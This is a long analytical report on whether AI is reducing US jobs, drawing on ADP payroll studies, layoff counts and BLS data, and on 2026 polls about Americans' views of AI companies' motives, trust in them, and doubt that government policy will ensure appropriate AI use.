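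Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table shows the difference in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed groups of occupations. The margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Difference (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7 |
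| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All of these | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation, partly because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Remote work explains little in these data. Education matters much more, since adjusting for it halves the estimate and leaves a result that could be due to chance.

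That is hard to interpret because education may be part of how AI affects employment. Language models are best at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may also remove some of AI's effect. Education cannot fully explain the gap, however, because it also appears in occupations that employ few graduates. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found a similar pattern in figures they later extended to early 2026. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, employment of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the occupations where exposure to AI had grown most and rose by about 3% where it had grown least. Among those without a bachelor's degree, the fall was about 15%.

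Another objection is that the decline began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then began to fall after mid-2020. By November 2022 it was back to roughly its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen about 17 points below that. A return to normal would explain only the decline up to November 2022.

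The most serious doubt is how well the result represents the country. ADP's clients include few very small firms, and the sample has too many people in exposed occupations. The difference between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, the comparable difference was 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points). They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may explain part of the gap. Some of the missing jobs may also have moved to small firms that ADP's data do not cover.

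The direction of the result seems fairly reliable for white-collar industries, but the 19% is not an estimate for the US. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June that "whatever it is, it's not going away," which leaves the cause open.

### Studies of the whole labor market

Studies of all workers together have mostly found little effect from AI. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) tracked the share of workers in each occupation over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, people should be leaving occupations exposed to it unusually fast. The shares were changing slightly faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI was widely used, and exposure to AI had no visible relation to employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes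 a later analysis with similar results, including no clear change in how long people from highly exposed occupations stay unemployed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two national studies, one Danish and one American, that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. It also describes effects on narrower groups, such as freelance writers, who are easy to overlook because they are not on an employer's payroll. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

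These findings are compatible with the ADP study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of its sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11% drop in employment among young workers in those occupations amounts to less than 0.7% of all jobs in the sample. A national survey could easily miss a change of that size, particularly when older workers' employment is growing.

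One study seems to show the opposite. ITIF reports that Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, in a working paper for Ramp Economics Lab, found that firms using AI intensively increased headcount by 10.2% and entry-level headcount by 12.0% in the two years after adopting it. ITIF calls this some of the strongest evidence yet that AI complements workers, which overstates the finding, because firms that are already growing may be more willing to spend on AI. Even if AI caused the growth, the adopters may have taken business from competitors that then cut staff, so the study does not show whether the country gained jobs.

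The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in June 2026 that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 US jobs a month, down from 16,000 in an April estimate, according to Puresource News. Over a year, that would be 132,000 jobs, equal to less than 0.1% of the roughly 165 million employed people in the US.

### The latest official figures

On December 4, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell to 4.0%, which *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes to people leaving the labor market. The labor force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year.

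The loss of 6,000 jobs in November is too small to mean much. In the same release, the bureau revised September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Job growth was slow but positive over the year before, averaging 67,000 a month, J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) shows.

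The industry figures in the November report show little sign of job losses caused by AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing lost 13,000, and government lost 12,000. Manufacturing gained 13,000, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, thinks employers have few people left to hire. If he is right, the number of jobs could stagnate or fall for years because the workforce is shrinking, and anyone who looked only at the total could wrongly blame AI.

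### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The total for the first eleven months was 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier, and government accounted for more than half of that decline.

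*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gives the report's figures for AI. Employers cited AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, or 28% of the total, and for 142,393 since January, or 21%. The January-to-November figure was up 160% on the same period of 2025. Employers have cited AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023, when Challenger began counting it separately.

These numbers could overstate the effect of AI. An employer cutting costs because of weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labor data do not support the employers' explanations. Challenger also counts plans, which can change and may take years to carry out. In November the household-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products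 companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, had the most cuts of any state, with 15,790. This one plan may account for much of the November increase. The count also leaves out any jobs that the same employers create.

The numbers may also be too low. Employers don't have to cite AI as a reason for layoffs, and for a long time few did. IT Brew (2025) reported in July that Challenger had attributed only 75 cuts that year to AI but about 20,000 to "technological updates", a category that can include AI. The *Challenger Report* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) put the year's count for AI at more than 50,000 by November, including 6,280 that month. AI cannot have become hundreds of times more disruptive in a few months, so much of that increase must reflect a change in what employers were willing to say. More importantly,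 layoff counts leave out people whom employers never hired, and the ADP data suggest that most of the adjustment is happening through reduced hiring.

### Does AI create more jobs than it destroys?

Press reports sometimes compare about 12,700 jobs lost to AI with 119,900 that data centers created. Both figures are for 2024 and come from ITIF, which published them in December 2025.

The 12,700 figure is Challenger's count of announced cuts that employers attributed to AI, and it has all the weaknesses just described. ITIF adds that this was 0.1% of all layoffs in 2024, which implies roughly 13 million layoffs, many times the number of cuts that employers announce in a year. ITIF evidently divided the announced cuts attributed to AI by layoffs of every kind. Employers don't announce or explain most layoffs, so the percentage is a poor measure of AI's true share.

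The 119,900 figure combines two estimates. About 8,900 of the jobs were for people who develop, train and operate AI models, so data centers did not create all of them. The other 110,000 or so were construction jobs, an estimate that assumes each large data center needs roughly 1,500 workers on site for up to three years. Those jobs end when construction is finished, and some of the workers would otherwise have built something else. Data centers create far fewer permanent jobs. Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against data centers, calculates that those in Virginia created one permanent job for every $54 million invested between 2020 and late 2025.

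ITIF repeated the 2024 comparison in June 2026, when it was already out of date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports newer Goldman Sachs figures of 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs at data centers. That is about 1.5 jobs created for every one lost, compared with more than nine in ITIF's figures. Neither count includes hiring that did not happen or jobs that cheaper goods and services may have created elsewhere, so neither can show whether AI adds jobs on balance.

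### Testing a forecast that has no date

These data can't prove the 65% wrong, because CBS News did not ask them when the jobs would go. The data count against the view that AI has already caused large job losses across the country, but they are much weaker evidence about 2030 or 2040. TechRepublic quotes the Yale researchers as saying that widespread disruption of workplaces has historically taken decades. Goldman's economists expect a shorter delay, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). They see no wave of AI layoffs yet and predict little change through 2027, but they expect displacement to have a larger effect after that.

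The forecast is also ambiguous, because a respondent who chose "decrease" may have meant fewer jobs than today or fewer than there would have been without AI. If Goldman's June estimate is right, an economy that added 67,000 jobs a month would have added about 78,000 without AI. The forecast would then be false so far if it meant fewer jobs than today, but already coming true, by a small amount, if it meant fewer than without AI. Payroll totals cannot test the second reading, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that federal agencies also lack public data on how new technologies affect hiring and firing.

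If AI moved from slowing recruitment to replacing staff, the shift would probably show up in who is affected before it showed up in the national total. Exposed workers should start losing their jobs more often, and the gap among the young should spread to people in their thirties and forties. Through June 2026, the ADP data showed neither change.

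## What people think AI companies are trying to do

In the May CBS News poll, 78% of respondents thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to replace workers, and the same share thought the companies wanted power. But 71% also thought the companies were seeking scientific and medical advances, and 68% thought they were trying to make tasks easier. Many respondents must therefore have attributed both kinds of motive to them.

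### How many people saw both good and bad motives

At least 49% of respondents must have said that AI companies are trying both to replace workers and to make scientific and medical advances. CBS News did not publish how many people gave each combination of answers, but 22% said no to the first question and 29% said no to the second, so at most 51% said no to at least one.

The true figure could be as high as 71%, but it would be about 55% (0.78 × 0.71) if people's answers to the two questions were unrelated. Careless respondents who say yes to everything would raise the figure somewhat. If they made up 7% of the sample, the minimum among everyone else would be about 45%.

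At least 27% of respondents said yes to all three motives of replacing workers, seeking power and making medical advances. The share who said yes to all four motives could be zero, because the "no" answers add up to 105%, enough for every respondent to have rejected at least one.

In its article on the poll, CBS News called power and replacing workers the "top motives" people saw. That could mislead, because respondents didn't rank the motives. Someone who thought a company cared almost entirely about curing disease and slightly about power would have given the same two answers as someone who thought the reverse. CBS News also didn't ask about making money, the most obvious business motive. People who think AI companies just want profits may have said yes to power as the closest option.

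### Motives, trust and expected results

A company's motive is what it wants. Trust, in these polls, is confidence that the company will behave responsibly, whatever its motive. An expected result is what someone thinks the company's work will lead to. A person can have a low opinion of a company on one of these and a high opinion on another, although people often confuse them.

Someone who thinks an AI company mainly wants power can still expect it to produce good medicine, since a drug that works would bring the company money, prestige and political allies. The same person might also refuse to trust it with her medical records. Someone else might believe the company sincerely wants to cure cancer but expect it to cut corners because a competitor is close behind.

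In the CBS News poll, 78% of respondents thought AI companies were encouraging the replacement of workers, but only 65% expected fewer jobs. So at least 13% thought companies were encouraging replacement but didn't expect fewer jobs. They may think the companies will fail to bring this about, or that other jobs will replace the lost ones.

There may be a similar gap between what people think companies are trying to do and what they expect to happen when it comes to making tasks easier. In the May 2026 poll, 68% said companies were trying to do this. In March 2025, 39% of workers told CBS News that AI would make jobs in their field easier over the next ten years or so, and 26% said it would make them harder. However, the earlier question was about respondents' own line of work and was asked more than a year before.

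Americans are much more hopeful about AI's effect on medicine than on jobs. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, both from a probability panel. In February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next 10 years and 16% expected a negative one. In June and July, 58% expected a negative effect on jobs and 12% expected a positive one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September poll, also describes optimism about scientific advances and concern about jobs.

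Hope for AI in medical research doesn't always extend to medical care. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 43% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, and 45% expected more harm than good.

### Party and age differences

The table shows the share of each group in the May CBS News poll that said yes to each motive.

| Group | Replace workers | More power | Scientific and medical advances | Easier tasks |
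|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 78% | 78% | 71% | 68% |
| Democrats | 83% | 83% | 70% | 65% |
| Independents | 79% | 77% | 68% | 62% |
| Republicans | 71% | 75% | 79% | 76% |
| Under 30 | 72% | 71% | 65% | 68% |
| 30–44 | 76% | 78% | 69% | 66% |
| 45–64 | 81% | 81% | 73% | 68% |
| 65 and over | 80% | 79% | 79% | 68% |

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the companies had good motives, and less likely to say they had bad ones. All four gaps between the parties are larger than the 6 or 7 points that chance could produce. Still, 71% of Republicans said the companies want to replace workers, and at least half said they want both to do that and to make scientific and medical advances (71 + 79 − 100 = 50). The percentages of Republicans who saw each of the four motives were within 8 points of each other, while Democrats were 18 points more likely to say the companies want power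 than to say they want to make tasks easier.

Democrats and Republicans disagree less about how AI will affect medical research than about whether companies are trying to make medical advances. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 57% of each party expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, while in the CBS poll the parties were 9 points apart on whether companies were trying to make medical advances. The comparison is rough because Annenberg counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, which may narrow the gap.

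Young adults were less likely than the oldest group to think AI companies want power or want to replace workers, though each gap is 8 points, barely more than its margin of error. They were also 14 points less likely to think the companies want to make scientific and medical advances, so they were not simply more favorable to the companies. Careless answers probably don't explain the 14-point gap, because careless respondents tend to say yes. Annenberg also found an age gap, with 43% of adults under 30 expecting AI to help medical research, compared with 63% of those 65 and over.

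Among white adults, 75% of those with a four-year degree thought companies were trying to make tasks easier, compared with 64% of those without one. Graduates use AI more, and people who have saved time with it may find that motive easier to believe.

### How far people trust the companies

In March 2026 CBS News reported that Americans did not have much confidence in AI companies to ensure that AI is used appropriately. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) had asked 5,119 adults on its probability panel how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Eight percent said a great deal or quite a bit, 25% said some, and 59% said not too much or none. The results were almost the same as in August 2024.

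The total stayed stable, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share with little or no confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The presidency changed hands between the two surveys, and some people may now judge the companies partly by how they feel about an administration that favors rapid AI development.

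Other pollsters have asked about businesses that use AI, most of which, such as banks and insurers, do not develop it. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The fall was larger among Republicans, from 41% to 35%. Pew found that Republicans have become more confident since 2024. The two findings could both be right if Republicans' trust rose from 2024 to 2025 and then fell partway back.

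Gallup found that trust dropped most among adults under 30. The share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, on a survey published in August 2026, also describes young people as suspicious of AI executives. Yet in the CBS poll this age group was the least likely to think that the companies wanted power. The published figures don't show whether this is because young people distrust companies for reasons other than the companies' motives, such as carelessness, or because the opt-in sample of young adults was unrepresentative.

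Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a narrower question, whether businesses were doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. Seventy-six percent of adults thought they were not, and 12% thought they were. This complaint is about disclosure, so a person could make it about a business that uses AI responsibly but doesn't tell its customers how.

Quinnipiac also asked whether the people or organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Only 5% said yes and 47% said no, while 46% said they didn't know enough to say. A year earlier, 37% had said no and 54% hadn't known enough, so most of the increase in "no" answers probably came from people who previously had no view.

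People who said they knew more about AI were more likely to have an opinion on whether its developers represent them. Among those who said they knew a great deal, 64% felt unrepresented, 9% felt represented and 27% didn't know enough to say. Among those who knew hardly anything, 29% felt unrepresented, 1% felt represented and 69% didn't know enough. In both groups, a large majority of those with an opinion felt unrepresented. Lack of knowledge seems to make people less sure of their answer but no more favorable to the developers.

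The CBS question on motives did not offer a "don't know enough" option, though it is at least as hard to answer as the question on which a large group chose that response. Many of the 78% may therefore have been guessing. Their guesses still reflect what people suspect of AI companies, but may change more easily than settled opinions.

### What company leaders have said

Company leaders have often said that AI will replace workers, usually as a forecast rather than a goal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic presented his prediction about junior office jobs as a warning. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, expects faster change. According to a Fortune headline shown beside Angelo's *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (2026), he gives it 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI".

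Executives who make such forecasts may not want the job losses they predict, but they also build and sell the systems that would do the work. A company that tells employers its product can do a clerk's job is encouraging them to replace clerks, even if its leaders regret the consequences. On that reading, the 78% were describing how companies sell AI, and their answer could be right even if the companies have no hidden motive.

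OpenAI came closer to making replacement an aim. In its 2018 charter, it defined the technology it wanted to build as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said the purpose was to benefit all of humanity. Such systems need not replace people, but employers would have an obvious reason to replace workers with them.

Executives may also exaggerate the disruption. Axios points out that such talk may appeal to investors and large corporate clients even if it puts consumers off. If that is why executives talk this way, their forecasts are weak evidence of how many jobs AI will replace, though they still suggest fairly strongly that executives are selling AI partly as a way to replace workers.

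Whether AI companies want power is harder to check against public statements, since few would admit to it. In the same charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and businesses, has spoken more openly about power, though he was discussing that of voters rather than companies. He told CNBC, Axios reports, that AI would reduce "the economic and therefore political power" of highly educated voters, often women and mostly Democrats, and improve the relative position of working-class people with vocational training. He justified the disruption on national security grounds, arguing that if AI did not support the military, it would be very hard to explain to Americans why they should bear the risk.

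*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that some leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. This seems to count against the idea that these leaders want power above all. A skeptic could reply that regulation may protect established companies from new competitors, and that leaders risk little by asking for a slowdown while President Trump opposes one.

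## The doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use

Most respondents in the May 2026 CBS News poll (67%) doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Seven in ten of these doubters chose "probably will not" rather than "certainly will not".

### What "will not" can mean

"U.S. government policy" presumably means federal policy, but some respondents may have had President Trump's policy in mind and others the policies of every administration for decades to come. The phrase also leaves out other possible restraints on AI, so someone who expects state laws or lawsuits to restrain companies could answer "will not" without being worried. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025) reports that 59% of Americans trusted their state government to handle state problems, while 38% trusted the federal government to handle domestic ones.

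"Will" asks for a prediction. A person who wants strict rules and a person who wants none can both predict that none will come.

Taken literally, "make sure" is a strict standard. Laws against drunk driving save lives without making sure that everyone drives sober. But the question begins with "in general", and respondents could answer "probably will", so many may not have taken "make sure" literally.

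"Appropriate" is the vaguest word in the question. Someone who thinks employers shouldn't replace clerks with AI and someone who thinks the government shouldn't stop them could both doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use.

Four imagined people show how different the reasons for answering "will not" can be:

- A teacher expects Congress to pass no law on AI, because its members cannot agree on one.
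- A programmer expects a law, but thinks the regulators will have too few experts to enforce it.
- A doctor expects rules so strict that hospitals will have to give up AI tools that would have saved lives.
- A police officer expects sensible rules, but believes that some people break every rule and that no policy can make sure of anything.

CBS News would count all four among the 67%, although the doctor wants less regulation and the police officer has no complaint about the government. The finding shows that most Americans do not expect federal policy to lead to what they consider appropriate use of AI, but not why, whom they blame or what they would prefer.

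Other polls suggest that few people share the doctor's view. In June and July, 8% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too much to regulate AI, while 68% said too little and 22% about the right amount. That question was about past regulation, and more people may fear that future rules will be excessive. Governing (2023) cites a Pew survey in which 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought government regulation of AI would go too far. Neither pollster asked whether any policy could work, so the share of people who agree with the police officer is unknown.

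The answer "will" is ambiguous too. Someone who expects the government to leave AI companies alone may think that this is the best way to ensure appropriate use. Some of the people who answered "will" may therefore favor having little government policy on AI.

### Trust, competence, effort and approval

Four other opinions are easy to confuse with this doubt: low trust in government generally, doubt that the government is competent to regulate AI, the view that it has done too little so far, and disapproval of the president's handling of AI. These views often go together, but a person can hold one without the others. For example, someone who trusts the government may still think that no regulator understands AI, and someone who thinks the government has done too little may expect a good law next year.

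*Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports from Pew's surveys that 17% of Americans in September 2025 trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. In 1958 the share was 73%. A larger share than 17%, 32%, expected government policy to ensure that AI is used appropriately, which suggests that doubt about AI policy is not just general distrust.

The difference seems to lie mostly among Republicans. On May 18–19, days after the CBS poll, the Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 18% of Democratic voters and 33% of Republican voters trusted the federal government to do the right thing at least a majority of the time. In the CBS poll, 20% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI. Democrats were about equally skeptical on both questions. Many Republicans apparently expected the government to get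 AI right without trusting it in general, perhaps because they like the president's approach to AI but dislike much of the rest of Washington. (The Napolitan survey covered only registered voters, so the comparison is rough.)

**Competence.** Fox News has asked registered voters three times how confident they are that the federal government can "properly regulate" AI. In April 2023, 39% had a great deal of confidence or some. The share was 38% in June 2025 and 36% in January 2026, when 63% lacked confidence (Fox News, 2026). Each poll had about 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points, so the decline could be due to chance. This stability is surprising because AI became far more capable and the presidency changed hands over the same period. Confidence did change substantially within each party, but in opposite directions, as the party figures below show.

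Americans' opinion of the government's overall performance has also fallen. In a Gallup poll, 43% said it is effective at improving people's lives, down from 51% in 2025 (Chalfant, 2026, *Fewer say US federal government improves their lives, poll finds*).

In March, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Thirteen percent said it was doing enough. The share with no answer fell from 16% to 13%, which matches most of the 5-point rise. Republicans, at least, seem to judge the government's current effort more harshly than its future policy. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, while 47% in the CBS poll doubted that its policy would ensure appropriate use. Some Republicans may expect the government to catch up.

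In late September, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 31% approved. The match with the 67% in the CBS poll is a coincidence. Someone could disapprove of the president for encouraging data centers, for example, and still expect Congress to pass good rules on how people use AI.

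People often mix these opinions. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, was frustrated by the president's opposition to AI regulation. She also doubted that the Democrats would do better, saying everyone in Washington was "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves". Either her complaint about current policy or her distrust of politicians in general would be reason enough to answer "will not".

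### The closest match in other polls

In February 2026 Pew asked how much confidence people had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". 1% said a great deal, 4% quite a bit, 20% some, 41% not too much and 26% none, while 7% were not sure (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew's question is close to the CBS question because it also concerns what the government can achieve and does not mention the president.

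Pew's result is the best evidence that the CBS finding is sound. Its 67% with little or no confidence is the same share as in the CBS poll. If "make sure" had set an impossibly high standard for many respondents, CBS should have found more doubt than Pew, which asked only about effective regulation. Instead, among people who gave an opinion, Pew found more doubt than CBS, 73% compared with 68%. Pew also used a probability panel, so the problems with opt-in samples cannot explain its result.

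However, a different Pew question found no majority on either side. In March 2025, 44% of Americans trusted "the U.S." a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, and 47% had little or no trust in it. On the confidence question, 29% had at least some confidence in August 2024, and 25% did in February 2026. The difference in wording is a more likely explanation than a 15-point rise in trust followed by a 19-point drop. The 2025 survey also asked about the European Union and China, and the US may look better beside China than by itself. "The U.S." also has more positive associations than "the U.S. government", and may bring to mind the country's courts, companies and engineers. So the two-thirds majority depends partly on the question naming the government.

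### Which groups are most doubtful

The table shows how each group answered in the CBS poll.

| Group | Probably will not | Certainly will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 47% | 20% | 67% |
| Democrats | 51% | 29% | 80% |
| Independents | 53% | 23% | 76% |
| Republicans | 38% | 9% | 47% |
| Liberals | 51% | 34% | 85% |
| Moderates | 50% | 18% | 68% |
| Conservatives | 40% | 11% | 51% |
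| Under 30 | 38% | 23% | 61% |
| 30–44 | 45% | 24% | 69% |
| 45–64 | 52% | 21% | 73% |
| 65 and over | 52% | 12% | 64% |
| Men | 45% | 20% | 65% |
| Women | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| White, with a four-year degree | 51% | 21% | 72% |
| White, without one | 49% | 18% | 67% |
| Black | 44% | 21% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 22% | 59% |

Democrats were 33 points more likely than Republicans to doubt that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, a wider gap than the 18 points on whether they expected job losses. Independents were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Conservatives were as evenly split as Republicans. Only about one in ten of either group was certain that policy would fail, compared with one in three liberals.

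Still, some of the doubters belong to the president's party. Among doubters who gave a party or called themselves independent, about 37% were Democrats, 41% independents and 22% Republicans.

The differences by sex and by education among white adults are small enough to be due to chance. The age differences are larger, with people aged 45 to 64 the most doubtful and adults under 30 the least. The low figure for young adults depends on the unusually high 13% who said policy "certainly will" work, some of whom may have answered carelessly. If that share had been 5%, as it was among people aged 30 to 44, and nothing else had changed, 66% of young adults would have been doubtful. In the Annenberg survey, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to say the government had done too little about AI (74%), so they are probably not more satisfied than older adults.

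### Does the doubt follow who holds the White House?

The party gap in May may reflect who was president more than the parties' views of AI. Gallup concluded in 2025 that trust in the federal government now depends mainly on which party controls it. In that year's survey, 92% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats trusted the executive branch.

CBS News published no earlier results for its question, so its data cannot show whether a different party used to be more doubtful. Other pollsters repeated their own questions under both presidents. AP-NORC (2026), for example, asked whether people had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies.

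| Question | Democrats under Biden | Democrats under Trump | Republicans under Biden | Republicans under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that government can properly regulate AI (Fox News, 2023 and 2025) | 50% | 30% | 31% | 52% |
| Trust the government always or most of the time (Bell, 2024 and 2025) | 35% | 9% | 11% | 26% |
| Trust information from federal agencies (AP-NORC, 2024 and 2026) | 72% | 41% | 26% | 49% |

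Republicans and Democrats switched positions on all three questions. In the Fox News polls, Republicans' confidence rose 21 points and Democrats' fell 20, so the overall figure hardly changed.

Pew Research Center's confidence question is the best test because it is the most similar to the CBS question. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in August 2024 to 74% in February 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Pew's party figures include independents who lean toward a party, which may be one reason Republicans were more doubtful in its survey than in the CBS poll.

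As a rough estimate, having their own party in the White House lowered doubt among Democrats and Republicans by about 15 points. When the other party held it, 74% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans were doubtful, an average of about 72%. When their own party held it, the shares were 54% and 61%, an average of about 57%. Most were doubtful even then, so partisanship can explain why the parties differ but not why most Americans are doubtful.

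The estimate is based on the false assumption that only the president changed. Democrats may have lost confidence because they dislike what the Trump administration has done about AI, as Stewart does, and not simply because a Republican is in charge. But general trust in the government moved in a similar way, which suggests that much of the shift had little to do with AI. In Bell's figures, overall trust fell from 22% in May 2024 to 17% in September 2025. In Pew's AI question, overall doubt rose from 62% to 67%. Democrats moved further than Republicans on both measures.

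Many people also doubt that either party would handle AI well. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own was better equipped to deal with AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% considered both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them.

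Pollsters can easily miss people who trust neither party on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) asked voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% named the Democrats, 46% the Republicans and only 3% neither. That result alone could suggest that nearly everyone trusts one of the parties. If everyone in the AP-NORC poll who trusted neither party also doubted government policy, they would make up more than half of the 67%.

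Only 25% of independents were confident in June 2025 that the government could properly regulate AI, a smaller share than among Democrats, whose party had just lost the White House. Gallup found that independents' trust in the federal government did not change meaningfully between 2024 and 2025, and that in both years it was closer to that of the party out of power.

Republicans' trust in the government may have weakened since the CBS poll. The Daily Beast reports that in a Fox News poll of June 12–15, 63% of Republicans said they did not trust the federal government, up from 48% a year earlier. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that by October, trust in the government's handling of domestic and international problems and in each of its three branches had reached record lows. If Republicans' views of AI policy have shifted the same way, their near-even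 split in May would now be a majority saying that policy "will not" ensure appropriate use.

### The link with expected job loss

CBS News (2026) reported that people who doubt government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI are "especially likely" to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but did not publish a figure for this group. In the overall results, 65% of adults expected fewer jobs and 67% doubted government policy. These shares add up to 132%, so at least 32% of adults must have held both views, and at most 65% did.

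In the poll, 65% expected fewer jobs and 67% doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. If the two answers were unrelated, about 44% would have given both (0.65 × 0.67). CBS found that doubters were more likely than others to expect job losses, so the true overlap must be above 44%.

Party explains part of this link, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans both to doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use and to expect fewer jobs. If the two answers were unrelated within each party, then based on the published party figures, 68% of doubters would have expected fewer jobs, compared with 63% of everyone else. The same calculation for liberals, moderates and conservatives gives 68% and 62%. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 points, so CBS presumably saw a larger one before calling doubters "especially likely" to expect job losses.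 If so, something besides politics connects the two views.

A general dislike of AI is the most obvious possible explanation for this doubt. People who think AI is bad for the country may expect the worst on every question about it, including whether anyone can control it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) supports this. Among people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the US, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 57% of those who expected equally positive and negative effects and 83% of those who expected a very negative impact. Daron Shaw, a Republican who helps conduct the Fox News polls, similarly said in 2023 that voters' skepticism about regulation probably reflected their opinion of the technology as well as of their leaders.

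Expecting job losses could also cause the doubt directly. Someone who thinks it is inappropriate to replace workers with AI, and is sure that companies will do it, has to conclude that government policy will not ensure appropriate use. Answering the jobs question first may have encouraged this reasoning.

Doubt about the government could also lead people to expect fewer jobs. Someone may believe that a capable government could protect jobs, by taxing automation or retraining workers, but expect this one to do nothing. If Congress passed a strong AI law that people believed in, she would worry less about jobs. But someone who doubts the government because she expects job losses would change her mind about it only if the law convinced her that companies would stop replacing workers.

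Careless answers may also account for some of the link. Anyone who clicked the first published answer both times ("increase" and "certainly will") would have appeared optimistic about both jobs and government policy. If 3% of the sample did this (about half of those who chose "certainly will"), and the two answers were unrelated among everyone else, 67% of doubters and 61% of the others would have expected fewer jobs. That gap is about as large as the one party differences would produce.

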